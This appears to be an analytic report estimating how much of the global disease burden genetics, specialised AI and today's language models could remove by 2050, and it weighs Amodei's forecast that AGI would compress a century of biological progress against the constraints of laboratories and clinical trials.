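| Use of genetics | Who benefits | When benefits become large | Extra burden removed by 2050, low | Extra burden removed by 2050, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating living patients | People with single-gene diseases, then people with high cholesterol | 2030s | 0% | 1.5% |
| Choosing drug targets | People with common diseases | 2040s | 0.5% | 2.5% |
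| Choosing or editing embryos | People not yet conceived | After 2085 | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | | | **0.5%** | **4%** |

The high figure for living patients assumes that a quarter of the people at risk of heart disease receive a gene edit that halves their risk, which removes 0.9% of all DALYs. The remaining 0.6% or so comes from single-gene diseases. The high figure for drug targets assumes that new drugs account for a quarter of the gains in the high conventional estimate, and that companies produce two-thirds more of them in the decade before 2050. These assumptions are guesses, and probably generous, since the conventional estimates already include some progress from genetics. They raise the most optimistic baseline from 36% to 40%, but add almost nothing by 2035.

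### Engineering more intelligent scientists

Genetics might also speed up medicine indirectly, by producing more capable researchers. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban on advanced AI, have suggested creating a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" to help the world reach superintelligence safely. The idea is attractive because these people would still be human. They would grow up among other people, and nobody could quickly make a million copies of them.

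Embryo selection would add few people with exceptionally high IQs. In 2019 Carmi and colleagues calculated that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise a child's expected IQ by only about 2.5 points. Small shifts in the average have larger proportional effects at the extremes, so this one would make a child about 1.7 times as likely to score above 145. But if one birth in a hundred involved selection, the number of people scoring that high would rise by less than 1%.

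Editing could in theory do far more. Since each variant has a tiny effect, it would probably require changes at hundreds of places in the genome. If that became possible in 2055, the first edited children would finish their scientific training in about 2080. Even a child conceived today through embryo selection would not have a doctorate until the mid-2050s. Some enthusiasts want to avoid the wait by editing the brains of living adults. That would require getting an editor into billions of neurons. If it made one unwanted change for every hundred correct ones, a thousand edits would leave about ten errors in each cell. Many of the variants may also have their effect while the brain is developing, in which case changing them in an adult would achieve little.

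There are also moral objections. Parents would be taking risks on behalf of children who cannot consent, for a benefit that goes largely to other people. Visscher and colleagues point to the history of eugenics, when governments sterilised people they considered inferior. They also worry that countries might feel forced to allow enhancement for fear of falling behind rivals, much as they now fear falling behind in AI.

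The plan has another weakness as an alternative to AGI, because more intelligent scientists would also be better at building AI. A ban on AGI would have to last until these scientists had grown up, and then restrain people much cleverer than those who wrote it.

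## What specialised AI and today's models can deliver

If companies or governments slowed the development of more general AI, hospitals and laboratories could keep using the systems they already have. Chemists would still have AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, radiologists would still have software that reads mammograms, and doctors could still consult the large language models behind today's chatbots. Developers could also keep building specialised AI, which usually needs far less computing power than the largest general models. The medical case for rushing to AGI should therefore count only the health gains beyond what all these systems can deliver.

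How much of this would still be possible during a slowdown depends on what is restricted. A limit on the largest training runs would hardly affect mammography software, but a cap on all AI chips would hold back drug-design companies too. Governments may also restrict some biological models because people could use them to design pathogens. The estimates below assume a slowdown aimed only at the most capable general models.

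### Finding and designing drugs

In July 2021 DeepMind published a predicted structure for every protein in the human body. Biologists had needed about 50 years to do half of that work in the laboratory, according to the AI news site Transformer. The problem suited machine learning unusually well because researchers had already collected a huge number of measured structures in a standard format, the answer was always a three-dimensional shape, and laboratories knew how to check it.

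Chemists designing a drug need to know a protein's shape, which molecules will attach to it and how firmly. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small drug-like molecules. Isomorphic Labs' newer design engine also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind (MoveTheNeedle.news (2026), *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*). In February the company reported that the engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of how molecules fit proteins. The drug company MSD has since agreed to combine its own data with the engine to look for cancer drugs (Robinson (2026), *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery*). But Isomorphic has not yet tested a drug in people.

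Other companies have got further. AI has probably contributed more to rentosertib than to any other drug. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within five years of diagnosis. Insilico's software identified a protein called TNIK as a target, then designed a pill to block it. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, one of the lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

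Insilico's phase 2a trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 mL in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 mL in the 17 on placebo. That is a large difference, since untreated patients lose roughly 200 mL a year. But the groups were so small that the margins of error for the two averages overlapped, and the trial was mainly meant to check safety. A phase 3 trial began in September 2026. It will give about 320 patients in China the drug or a placebo for a year, and the main results are due in October 2029.

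In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues made the first count of how AI-discovered drugs fare in clinical trials. Of the 24 that had completed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 (88%) had succeeded. Of the ten that had completed phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work, four (40%) had succeeded. The FDA gives typical success rates of about 70% for phase 1 and 33% for phase 2. With so few drugs, chance could explain both differences. The true rate for AI-discovered drugs could lie between 68% and 97% in phase 1 and between 12% and 74% in phase 2.

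Two years later, the results are much the same. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that AI-discovered drugs still tend to do better in phase 1 but may lose that advantage in later trials. We would expect this if AI had become good at designing safe molecules but little better at choosing targets. If the phase 1 success rate rose from 70% to 88% and nothing else changed, the share of drugs that get from a first trial to approval would rise from about one in ten to one in eight.

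Drug candidates still often fail because their developers chose the wrong target. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug candidate for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the candidate failed in an early trial. As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

AI can also help fill clinical trials, which often run late because researchers cannot find enough suitable patients. At the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, Ozan Unlu and colleagues randomly divided 4,476 candidates for a heart failure trial into two groups. Staff searched one group's records by hand and the other's with a tool built on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. They enrolled 35 patients with the tool and 19 without it. Faster recruitment brings results sooner, but it doesn't shorten the time a trial has to follow its patients.

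### When to credit AI with a drug

Almost every new drug now involves some machine learning, so a company can call nearly any new drug an AI drug. A stricter rule is to credit AI only with the extra health patients gain because AI did something other methods would have done later, worse or not at all. The credit then goes to the type of AI that did the work, so a specialised program's success in 2020 is not evidence of what AGI would add.

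By this rule, AI would deserve most of the credit for rentosertib if the drug works, since AI supplied both an unexpected target and the molecule.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is a harder case. Pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the FDA is due to decide on it in mid-March 2027, so it will probably be the first drug that newspapers describe as AI-designed. The evidence that it works is strong. In two trials with 693 and 1,108 patients (sizes from Chovatiya, *Q&A*, 2026), about 70% of those who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo.

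But scientists already knew the target, a protein called TYK2, and patients could already get a TYK2 pill, deucravacitinib. Any credit for how zasocitinib was designed is therefore limited to its advantage over that pill. In a direct comparison, zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in 36.5% of patients and deucravacitinib in 13.9% (Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*). That is a real improvement, but chemists and physics-based simulation also contributed to it. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered zasocitinib, used machine learning together with the simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and its head of research says that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

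The effect on the world's health would also be small. About 64 million people have psoriasis (Everson, 2026, *Takeda's zasocitinib shows high rates of skin clearance*). If the average sufferer loses 6% of full health, psoriasis accounts for about 3.8 million DALYs a year, or 0.14% of the world total.

In August 2026, good news about a Moderna cancer vaccine led many people in the technology industry to say AI was now discovering cancer vaccines. Transformer called this "a huge stretch". Moderna had used machine learning, as most large biomedical projects do, but the first human trials began in September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and laboratory work had started years earlier. Under the crediting rule, the older machine learning gets credit for whatever share of the benefit depended on it, and chatbots get none. The vaccine is therefore part of the baseline, and a reason to think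 medicine can advance without AGI.

The rule also gives no credit for a discovery that never reaches patients. In 2020, MIT researchers used AI to discover halicin, a promising antibiotic. Patients still cannot get it because new antibiotics lose money, according to *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026).

### Screening and diagnosis

The best evidence that AI helps patients comes from breast screening. In many European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to screening supported by AI. The software sorted the images by risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists using it found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and did 44% fewer readings.

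Finding more cancers helps only if they would have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a mammogram has missed them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a fall of 12%. The difference was 82 cancers against 93, and the uncertainty interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial did not establish a reduction, although news coverage such as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presented it as established. The trial aimed to show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded.

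The same counts leave some doubt about whether finding the extra cancers helped the women. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. The other 65 may have been slow-growing tumours that would have appeared later, in which case early treatment could save some lives. Or some might never have caused harm, and those women were treated unnecessarily. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel favours the first explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should help settle the question. None of the trial's analyses measured deaths.

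Even on the hopeful view, the effect on deaths would be modest. Screening cuts breast cancer deaths by about a fifth among women invited to it. AI support raised the share of cancers caught at screening from 74% to 81%, a proportional gain of 9%. If the reduction in deaths grew by the same proportion, deaths would fall by about another 2%. Breast cancer kills some 700,000 women a year (*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*), so this would save around 13,000 lives a year if every country had good screening, but most don't have it. AI might do more good by saving radiologists' time, which could let countries with few radiologists start screening.

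AI also helps with other kinds of images. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial with 685 patients in which doctors who used AI during colonoscopy found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 55% of patients, compared with 40% without AI. Most of the additional growths were small. Another system detects eye damage from diabetes without a specialist, so it is useful in places without eye doctors. It caught 87% of cases in a study of 900 people.

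Doctors may lose skills by relying on AI tools. In one study, doctors found adenomas in 28% of colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22% of those they did without it afterwards. Since the researchers only compared results before and after, something else may have caused the fall.

### Language models in the clinic

Most diagnosis involves more than looking at an image. Doctors have to ask the right questions, weigh several explanations and decide what to do. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 Americans a year. An AI adviser that prevented a tenth of these deaths and disabilities would be very valuable.

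So far, doctors have gained less from language models than the models' own scores suggest. In a randomised trial with written cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Apparently many doctors did not know how to use the model's advice or did not trust it.

A more recent trial in cardiology went better. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) gave nine general cardiologists the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. For each patient, one cardiologist made an assessment alone and another made one with AMIE, a Google system built on a general model and adapted to the task with specialists' help. Specialists who did not know which assessments were aided found significant errors in 24% of the unaided ones and 13% of the aided ones. But the trial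 used old records, so it could not show whether any patient would have lived longer. The cardiologists also reported that in 6.5% of cases AMIE had made up something that probably mattered clinically.

The most important test so far took place in Kenya, where clinical officers with three years' training do much of the work that doctors do in richer countries. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that reads their notes and warns of possible mistakes. The tool used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and cost four cents per patient.

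Among 9,691 patients, those whose officers had the tool were more likely to get an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 2.2% of these patients and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher, which is compatible with a useful benefit or with none. Few patients in primary care become seriously ill within two weeks, and Agweyu and colleagues say a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

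Individual patients do benefit. Michigan Public (2026) describes a child who needed a specialist and perhaps surgery, and whom a clinical officer would have sent home if not for the tool. However, in a sample of 1,000 serious warnings, officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases, although experts judged 92% of it mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 visits from 2024 and found harmful recommendations from the tool in 7.8% of them. In 8.0%, the tool completely removed a risk that the clinician had created.

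Current models are much better than GPT-4o and should give less harmful advice. Getting clinicians to act on good advice is a separate problem, though better training and design may help. The possible gain is large because poor care kills about 5 million people a year, by Kruk and colleagues' estimate. If tools like this prevented one in ten of those deaths, less than half the improvement suggested by the Kenyan trial's central estimate, they would save 500,000 people a year. That is almost 40 times the figure for mammography, and it would require no new drug and no stronger model than those already on sale.

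### Whether cancer research needs more intelligence

Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that the intelligence needed for cancer research is already available. In a March 2026 essay, she writes that "today's AI already addresses real intelligence and efficiency gaps in drug development". She means specialised tools, which researchers train on carefully chosen data to answer a particular question. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, she gives toxicity as an example. Chemists have large libraries of compounds known to be safe or harmful in people, so a model trained on them can predict whether a new compound will be toxic.

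In her roadmap, Javorsky proposes more funding for ten kinds of AI tool, whose uses include finding drug targets, detecting cancer in blood samples, finding new uses for old drugs and running trials. She would pair this with work that AI cannot do by itself, namely building a national collection of cancer data that links patients' genes and scans to their later outcomes, and developing biological markers that show early whether a treatment is working. She also wants public money for promising drugs that no company can profit from. All of this could begin now, and if it worked, it would raise the baseline against which AGI's medical benefits should be compared.

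Part of her argument is weak. The American cancer death rate has long been falling and drug approvals have recovered, which undercuts her claim that cancer deaths and drug approvals have stayed largely flat while medical knowledge has exploded. If that claim were true, it would suggest that more intelligence achieves little. She also contrasts the US National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion budget with the $540 billion she expects private investors to spend on superintelligence in 2026. The contrast shows how little the United States spends on cancer research, but most of the $540 billion would not go to cancer if AI companies stopped building.

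Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, agrees with much of her essay but thinks she underrates the need for better AI. In *F Cancer*, he argues that beating cancer will also take systems that can reason about chemistry and biology much more deeply than present ones. A specialised tool answers the question a scientist gives it. AlphaFold can predict the shape of any protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, but it cannot determine which to block, or which experiment would show that a popular theory is wrong. Scientists have spent decades and billions of dollars on mistaken theories, so better judgement about what to test could be worth more than faster chemistry. Even a sceptical *Transformer* article on AI cures accepts that superhuman AI could help researchers decide which experiments are worth running.

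This objection applies better to specialised tools than to today's general models, which can already propose experiments. In 2025 Google's AI co-scientist, built on the Gemini 2.0 model, suggested existing drugs to try against a form of leukaemia, and some of them stopped the cancer cells growing in the laboratory. The same year Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, planned experiments, analysed their results and proposed treating a common cause of blindness with an eye drug already sold in Japan. General models have improved greatly since then.

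Nobody has yet shown that ideas from such systems succeed in patients more often than scientists' own. Phase 2 trials are the best test, because drugs aimed at the wrong target usually fail there. If drugs based on today's models start to pass phase 2 much more than a third of the time, Javorsky will have been largely right, and AGI will have less to add. If they keep failing at the usual rate, Marcus's view will look stronger. Amodei conceded in August that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

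### Low and high estimates

The table gives the share of today's burden that specialised AI and existing general models could remove beyond what conventional medicine and genetics are likely to achieve.

| Disease group | Share of DALYs, 2023 | By 2035, low | By 2035, high | By 2050, low | By 2050, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections, maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions | 24% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
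| Cardiovascular disease | 15% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 7% |
| Cancer | 10% | 0% | 3% | 2% | 12% |
| Other non-communicable diseases | 39% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Injuries | 11% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| **All causes** | **100%** | **0%** | **1.5%** | **1%** | **7%** |

Most of the high total for 2050 comes from new drugs. In the high estimate for conventional medicine, new drugs account for about a quarter of the 36% reduction, or 9 percentage points, which is a third of a point a year if spread evenly from 2023. If AI doubled the output of useful drugs from 2035, it would therefore remove another 5% of the burden by 2050. Better decisions in clinics would add about 1% if they prevented one in ten deaths from poor care, and better screening and diagnosis might add up to another 1%. The split between disease groups is a guess. Cancer has the highest percentage because both drug designers and screening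 programmes concentrate on it.

The low estimates assume that AI-designed drugs keep failing in phase 2 at the usual rate and that clinicians keep ignoring most of the advice they get. In either case, little can change by 2035 except through tools that clinics can adopt immediately. Trials of GB-0895, another leading candidate and an AI-optimised antibody for severe asthma, should report in late 2028 or early 2029, and rentosertib's main trial should report later still.

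Adding these figures to those for conventional medicine and genetics gives a baseline reduction of 6% to 20% by 2035 and about 17% to 47% by 2050. The upper figures may count some progress twice, since drug companies already use AI and genetic evidence together. Even if the upper figures are right, more than half of today's burden would remain in 2050.

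## How far AGI could speed up medicine

In 2024, Amodei argued that AGI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". This is the best-known forecast of how quickly AGI could eliminate the disease that other methods would leave behind.

### The argument for a compressed century

Amodei draws on economics to argue that more intelligence adds little to research that is short of something else, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five limits that hold research back however clever the researchers are: the speed at which cells, animals and machines work; a lack of necessary data; systems too chaotic to predict; laws, habits and institutions that restrict what people can do; and the laws of physics. He expects most of these limits to loosen over time as AI finds ways round them,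 for example by inventing a laboratory test that replaces an experiment on live animals.

Many biologists doubt that AI can achieve much when the data are poor. Amodei replies that they are thinking of AI as a tool for analysing results. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that does all of a biologist's work, including choosing experiments, inventing instruments and directing robots or human assistants.

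The tenfold speed-up comes from his view of how biology advances. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress. His examples include CRISPR, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He thinks having more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have been made years earlier, and they often come from small, neglected projects, so money does not seem to be the main constraint. Most do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

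CRISPR is his main example of a late discovery. He writes that biologists had known of it as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. In fact, biologists in the 1980s had only noticed some oddly repetitive DNA and did not know what it did. The crucial clue came in 2005, when they matched parts of it to the DNA of viruses, using databases that barely existed twenty years earlier. Better thinking might have saved several years, but probably not 25. And after the editing tool appeared in 2012, the first treatment based on it took another 11 years to win approval.

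Ten times as many major discoveries would also not necessarily bring ten times as much progress. Suppose these discoveries account for half of progress and the other half continues at its usual pace. If the two halves add up, progress becomes 5.5 times as fast, and ten years bring 55 years' worth. If every advance needs both kinds of work, one after the other, the slow half limits the overall speed, and progress becomes less than twice as fast. Amodei gets the factor of ten by assuming that everything else in medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries.

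He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, because researchers must repeat some experiments and learn from each result. But he thinks a very effective drug could get through its trials in about a year, so even "a few tries" would fit into a decade.

### Forecasts by disease

| Condition | Amodei's forecast for the 5–10 years after powerful AI | His reservations |
|---|---|---|
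| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all of it | Drug-resistant strains may persist, and eradication depends on reducing poverty |
| Cancer | Cases and deaths fall by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers may remain |
| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it, and gene editing cures most living patients | Diseases that affect cells throughout the body may take longest |
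| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Heart disease, diabetes, obesity and autoimmune disease | Much better treatment | Few, since he thinks most are easier than cancer |
| Depression, schizophrenia, addiction and PTSD | Cures or very effective treatment for most patients | Conditions that come from the brain's structure may be harder |
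| Ageing | Lifespan doubles to about 150 | Nobody may be able to confirm it within the period |

"Powerful AI" is Amodei's preferred term for roughly what others call AGI. He admits that he compiled the list without a rigorous method and that it will probably prove wrong in its details. He wrote in 2024 that everything on it might happen within 7 to 12 years, or between 2031 and 2036, if AI develops on an aggressive timetable.

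Some of these forecasts would take more than a century to achieve at the present pace. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and Amodei concludes that we are on track to eliminate most cancer this century. But at that rate, deaths would fall by 64% in 50 years, 87% in 100 and 95% in almost 150. Doubling the lifespan would be even harder. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century mostly because fewer children died, and even treatments that halved the speed of ageing would raise the average lifespan only to about 115.

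The estimates for conventional medicine give a rough idea of how much disease a compressed century would remove. If conventional medicine removes 15% to 36% of the burden of disease by 2050, and keeps removing the same proportion of the remaining burden each year, it will remove 26% to 56% in 50 years and 45% to 81% in 100. Doing that within a decade would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would fall well short of ending disease. Even these figures may be too high for AGI, since much of conventional progress comes from giving existing treatments to more people.

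### Limits in the laboratory

Cancer researchers have no dataset comparable to the protein structures that AlphaFold learned from, and Transformer explains why they cannot easily assemble one. Scientists usually have to kill a cell to find out what is in it, so they get a single snapshot of a tumour that keeps changing. Laboratories have decades of results, but many are in paper notebooks or obsolete file formats, and often nobody wrote down the details that mattered. AGI could probably make much better use of these records than people have, but it could not recover measurements that nobody took. Several companies are now running large-scale experiments mainly to produce data for future AI models.

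Javorsky goes further. She told the Center for Humane Technology that biology lacks basic rules, like those of physics, from which an AI could work out how a body behaves. She says that even if AI chips covered the whole Earth, they could not simulate one minute of a person's biology from physics. This proves less than she suggests, because drug designers do not need to simulate every atom. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. Her evidence from animals is more troubling, because more than 90% of the treatments that cure cancer in mice fail in people, and nobody yet knows how to tell in advance which will work.

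Biology experiments also have to wait for cells to grow. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, Niko McCarty notes that human cells divide about once a day, and that copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, takes up to a week. At a week each, 100 such steps in sequence take about two years. More intelligence would not make each step much faster, but an AI that chose its experiments well enough to need only 20 steps would finish in five months. McCarty also sees ways to shorten the steps, such as replacing *E. coli*, the bacterium in which many laboratories grow DNA, with a faster-growing one. *E. coli* divides every 20 minutes, and a bacterium from a salt marsh divides in less than half that time.

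The cost of materials limits how many experiments laboratories can run at once. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 per letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but has not fallen since 2020. Robots could do more of the work, but they still handle surprises badly. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs FutureHouse, on a project that kept failing for six months because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. A robot would have had to notice an unexpected oily film. Jacob Kimmel, head of the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that engineers still cannot build anything like the human hand. Transformer expects it to take years, if not decades, before robots can handle a wriggling mouse pup.

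AGI could avoid part of this problem by directing human technicians, as Amodei suggests. The United States alone has more than 500,000 life scientists, who could run better experiments under its direction without any new robots. Running ten times as many experiments would be harder, because Javorsky argues that science already has more researchers than it can supply with laboratory space. Amodei can reply that a thousand ordinary researchers are no substitute for one who sees what everyone else has missed, but large numbers of brilliant researchers would still need laboratories.

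### Why trials take years

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei suggested that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better drug is more likely to pass, but researchers still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait to see what happens.

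Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many older women. A rat model predicts unusually well which drugs will work, so 84% of final-stage trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet the osteoporosis trials take three to five years, enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Researchers need that many patients to show that a drug prevents fractures, because fractures are rare and unpredictable. Only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

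For other diseases, it takes even longer to find out whether a treatment works. Doctors have to wait five years to learn whether a cancer drug increases the chance of five years without a relapse. With a treatment for ageing, researchers could wait decades to see whether people live longer, and Kimmel says they cannot practically run such experiments on large numbers of primates either.

Long trials also affect which drugs companies develop. The economists Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found in 2015 that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. US regulators usually accept early signs of benefit for blood cancers, but do so only about half the time for solid tumours. The economists estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. Teslo expects that if AI improves drugs but trials stay slow, companies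 will concentrate on diseases where trials give quick results and neglect ageing.

Regulators delay drugs much more through the evidence they demand than through the time they take to review it, because the evidence required determines how long trials have to be. According to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), the FDA has cut its average review from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992. Trials grew longer, from an average of 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 in 2014–2018. If the FDA approved every drug on the day it received the application, patients would get new drugs less than a year sooner on average.

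### A drug pipeline with unlimited intelligence

Faster thinking would shorten only part of drug development. Suppose a drug takes 12 years from idea to approval, with four years of thinking and design, seven of trials and one of review. OpenAI's figures are similar, with 12 to 15 years in total and a median of 8.3 in clinical development. An AI that did all the thinking and design instantly would still leave eight years of trials and review, so development would be only 1.5 times as fast, however intelligent the AI was. This overstates the gain, because much of the work before trials is experiments on cells and animals rather than thinking.

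AGI would do more if its drugs were also better. The next table assumes that companies begin trials of 100 drugs a year and that one in ten wins approval. Each row adds a change to the row above. Trial capacity is the number of drugs that hospitals and other sites can test at once.

| Change | Years from idea to approval | Drugs entering trials each year | Drugs approved each year | Trial capacity needed (today = 1) |
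|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Instant thinking and design | 8 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Trials take half as long | 4.5 | 100 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Success rate doubles | 4.5 | 100 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Companies use the spare capacity | 4.5 | 200 | 40 | 1 |
| Companies test ten times as many drugs as today | 4.5 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |

Shorter trials and a higher success rate would therefore quadruple the number of new drugs without any more trial sites. Running more projects in parallel would raise output further, but each drug would still take 4.5 years. Trial capacity could also run out. The consultancy Bain reports that more than half of trial sites are already short of capacity, and Javorsky points out that there is no way to produce more patients.

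Parallel projects can shorten the wait for a cure if drugs would otherwise be tried one after another. If ten candidates each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 65%. At 20% each, it is 89%. But if all ten depend on the same mistaken theory, they will probably fail together, and researchers will have to start another round with what they have learned. Three full rounds of 4.5 years take 13.5 years, whereas three one-year rounds take three. Much of the disagreement about Amodei's timetable is over how many rounds AGI would need and how long each would last.

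### Larger effects and earlier signs of benefit

Amodei's best reply is that trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need large trials to tell whether it does more good than harm.

The statistics support him. For a trial that compares two equal groups, a standard formula gives the number of deaths researchers must record to have a 90% chance of detecting a drug's effect:

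deaths needed ≈ 42 / (ln *r*)²

Here *r* is the death rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. A trial needs about 840 deaths to detect the effect of a drug that cuts the death rate by 20%, but fewer than 90 for one that halves it. With 2,000 patients and a 5% annual death rate in the untreated group, the trial would take about 12 years for the weaker drug and a little over a year for the stronger one.

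Moderna settled on the genetic sequence of its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's sequence, so almost all the remaining time went on testing and manufacture. In Pfizer's trial of more than 40,000 people, 170 infections were enough to show that the vaccine worked, because 162 of them were in the placebo group. Amodei says regulators approved COVID vaccines in nine months and could arguably have done so in two. Javorsky objects that COVID is a poor guide to cancer or Alzheimer's disease. People who caught it usually fell ill within days, volunteers were plentiful, and scientists had already been working on mRNA vaccines for a decade.

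Osteoporosis shows that a high success rate doesn't make trials short, but a far more powerful drug might not need such long ones. Teslo acknowledges that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. But a large benefit doesn't speed up the discovery of rare or delayed harms. If 1,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 300,000 cases among 100 million users. Doctors might accept that risk for a dying patient, but not for a healthy person who takes a pill to prevent dementia. And if a preventive drug works only when people start it 15 years before symptoms appear, a one-year trial won't show its benefit, even if the drug works perfectly.

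For slow diseases, researchers would need surrogate endpoints, measurements that predict whether patients will live longer or feel better. Falling LDL cholesterol, for example, predicts fewer heart attacks. Relying on a bad surrogate can kill patients. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would save lives. A trial then found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

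AI could help find better surrogate markers, but Transformer notes that researchers need results from human trials to show that a marker predicts survival, and for now those trials are still slow. Data from past trials can partly solve this problem. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as an endpoint for osteoporosis, and says the main obstacles were scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process. Bone researchers could draw on trials of drugs that worked, but ageing researchers can't, because nobody has yet shown that a drug slows ageing in people. The first successful treatment may therefore have to be tested in a slow trial, without a surrogate.

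### Reforms that would help without AGI

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei put more weight on regulation than he had before. He wrote that drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the American and European regulatory pipelines, partly because the rules are based on the assumption that most candidates are ineffective or unsafe. He warned that without reform AI would "simply jam or overload this system". He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI predictions in place of some experiments, and to prepare for drugs that work far better than expected.

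In *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (Petrie-Flom Center, 2026), law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi sensibly propose that regulators ask what uncertainty each requirement is meant to resolve, and accept any evidence that resolves it. Laboratory tests can show that a biosimilar, a near copy of an existing biological medicine, closely matches the original, so a new trial of its benefits may add little. A drug based on an untested theory of Alzheimer's disease needs a clinical trial, even if the AI that designed it gives it a high chance of working.

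Many of the proposed reforms do not depend on AGI.

| Reform | Does it need AGI? |
|---|---|
| Let ethics committees approve most early trials, and have companies notify the regulator | No. Australia already does this |
| Drop unnecessary efficacy trials for biosimilars | No. US regulators increasingly accept the case for it |
| Use AI to choose trial sites, find patients and draft paperwork | No. Today's models can help |
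| Pool data from old trials to test surrogate endpoints | No, though better AI might find more candidates |
| Compare patients with records of past patients instead of a new control group | No, but it is risky when the drug's effect is small |
| Replace some animal safety tests with AI predictions | Probably not. Specialised models already predict toxicity |
| Approve drugs quickly when early effects are very large | No, but AGI might produce more drugs that qualify |

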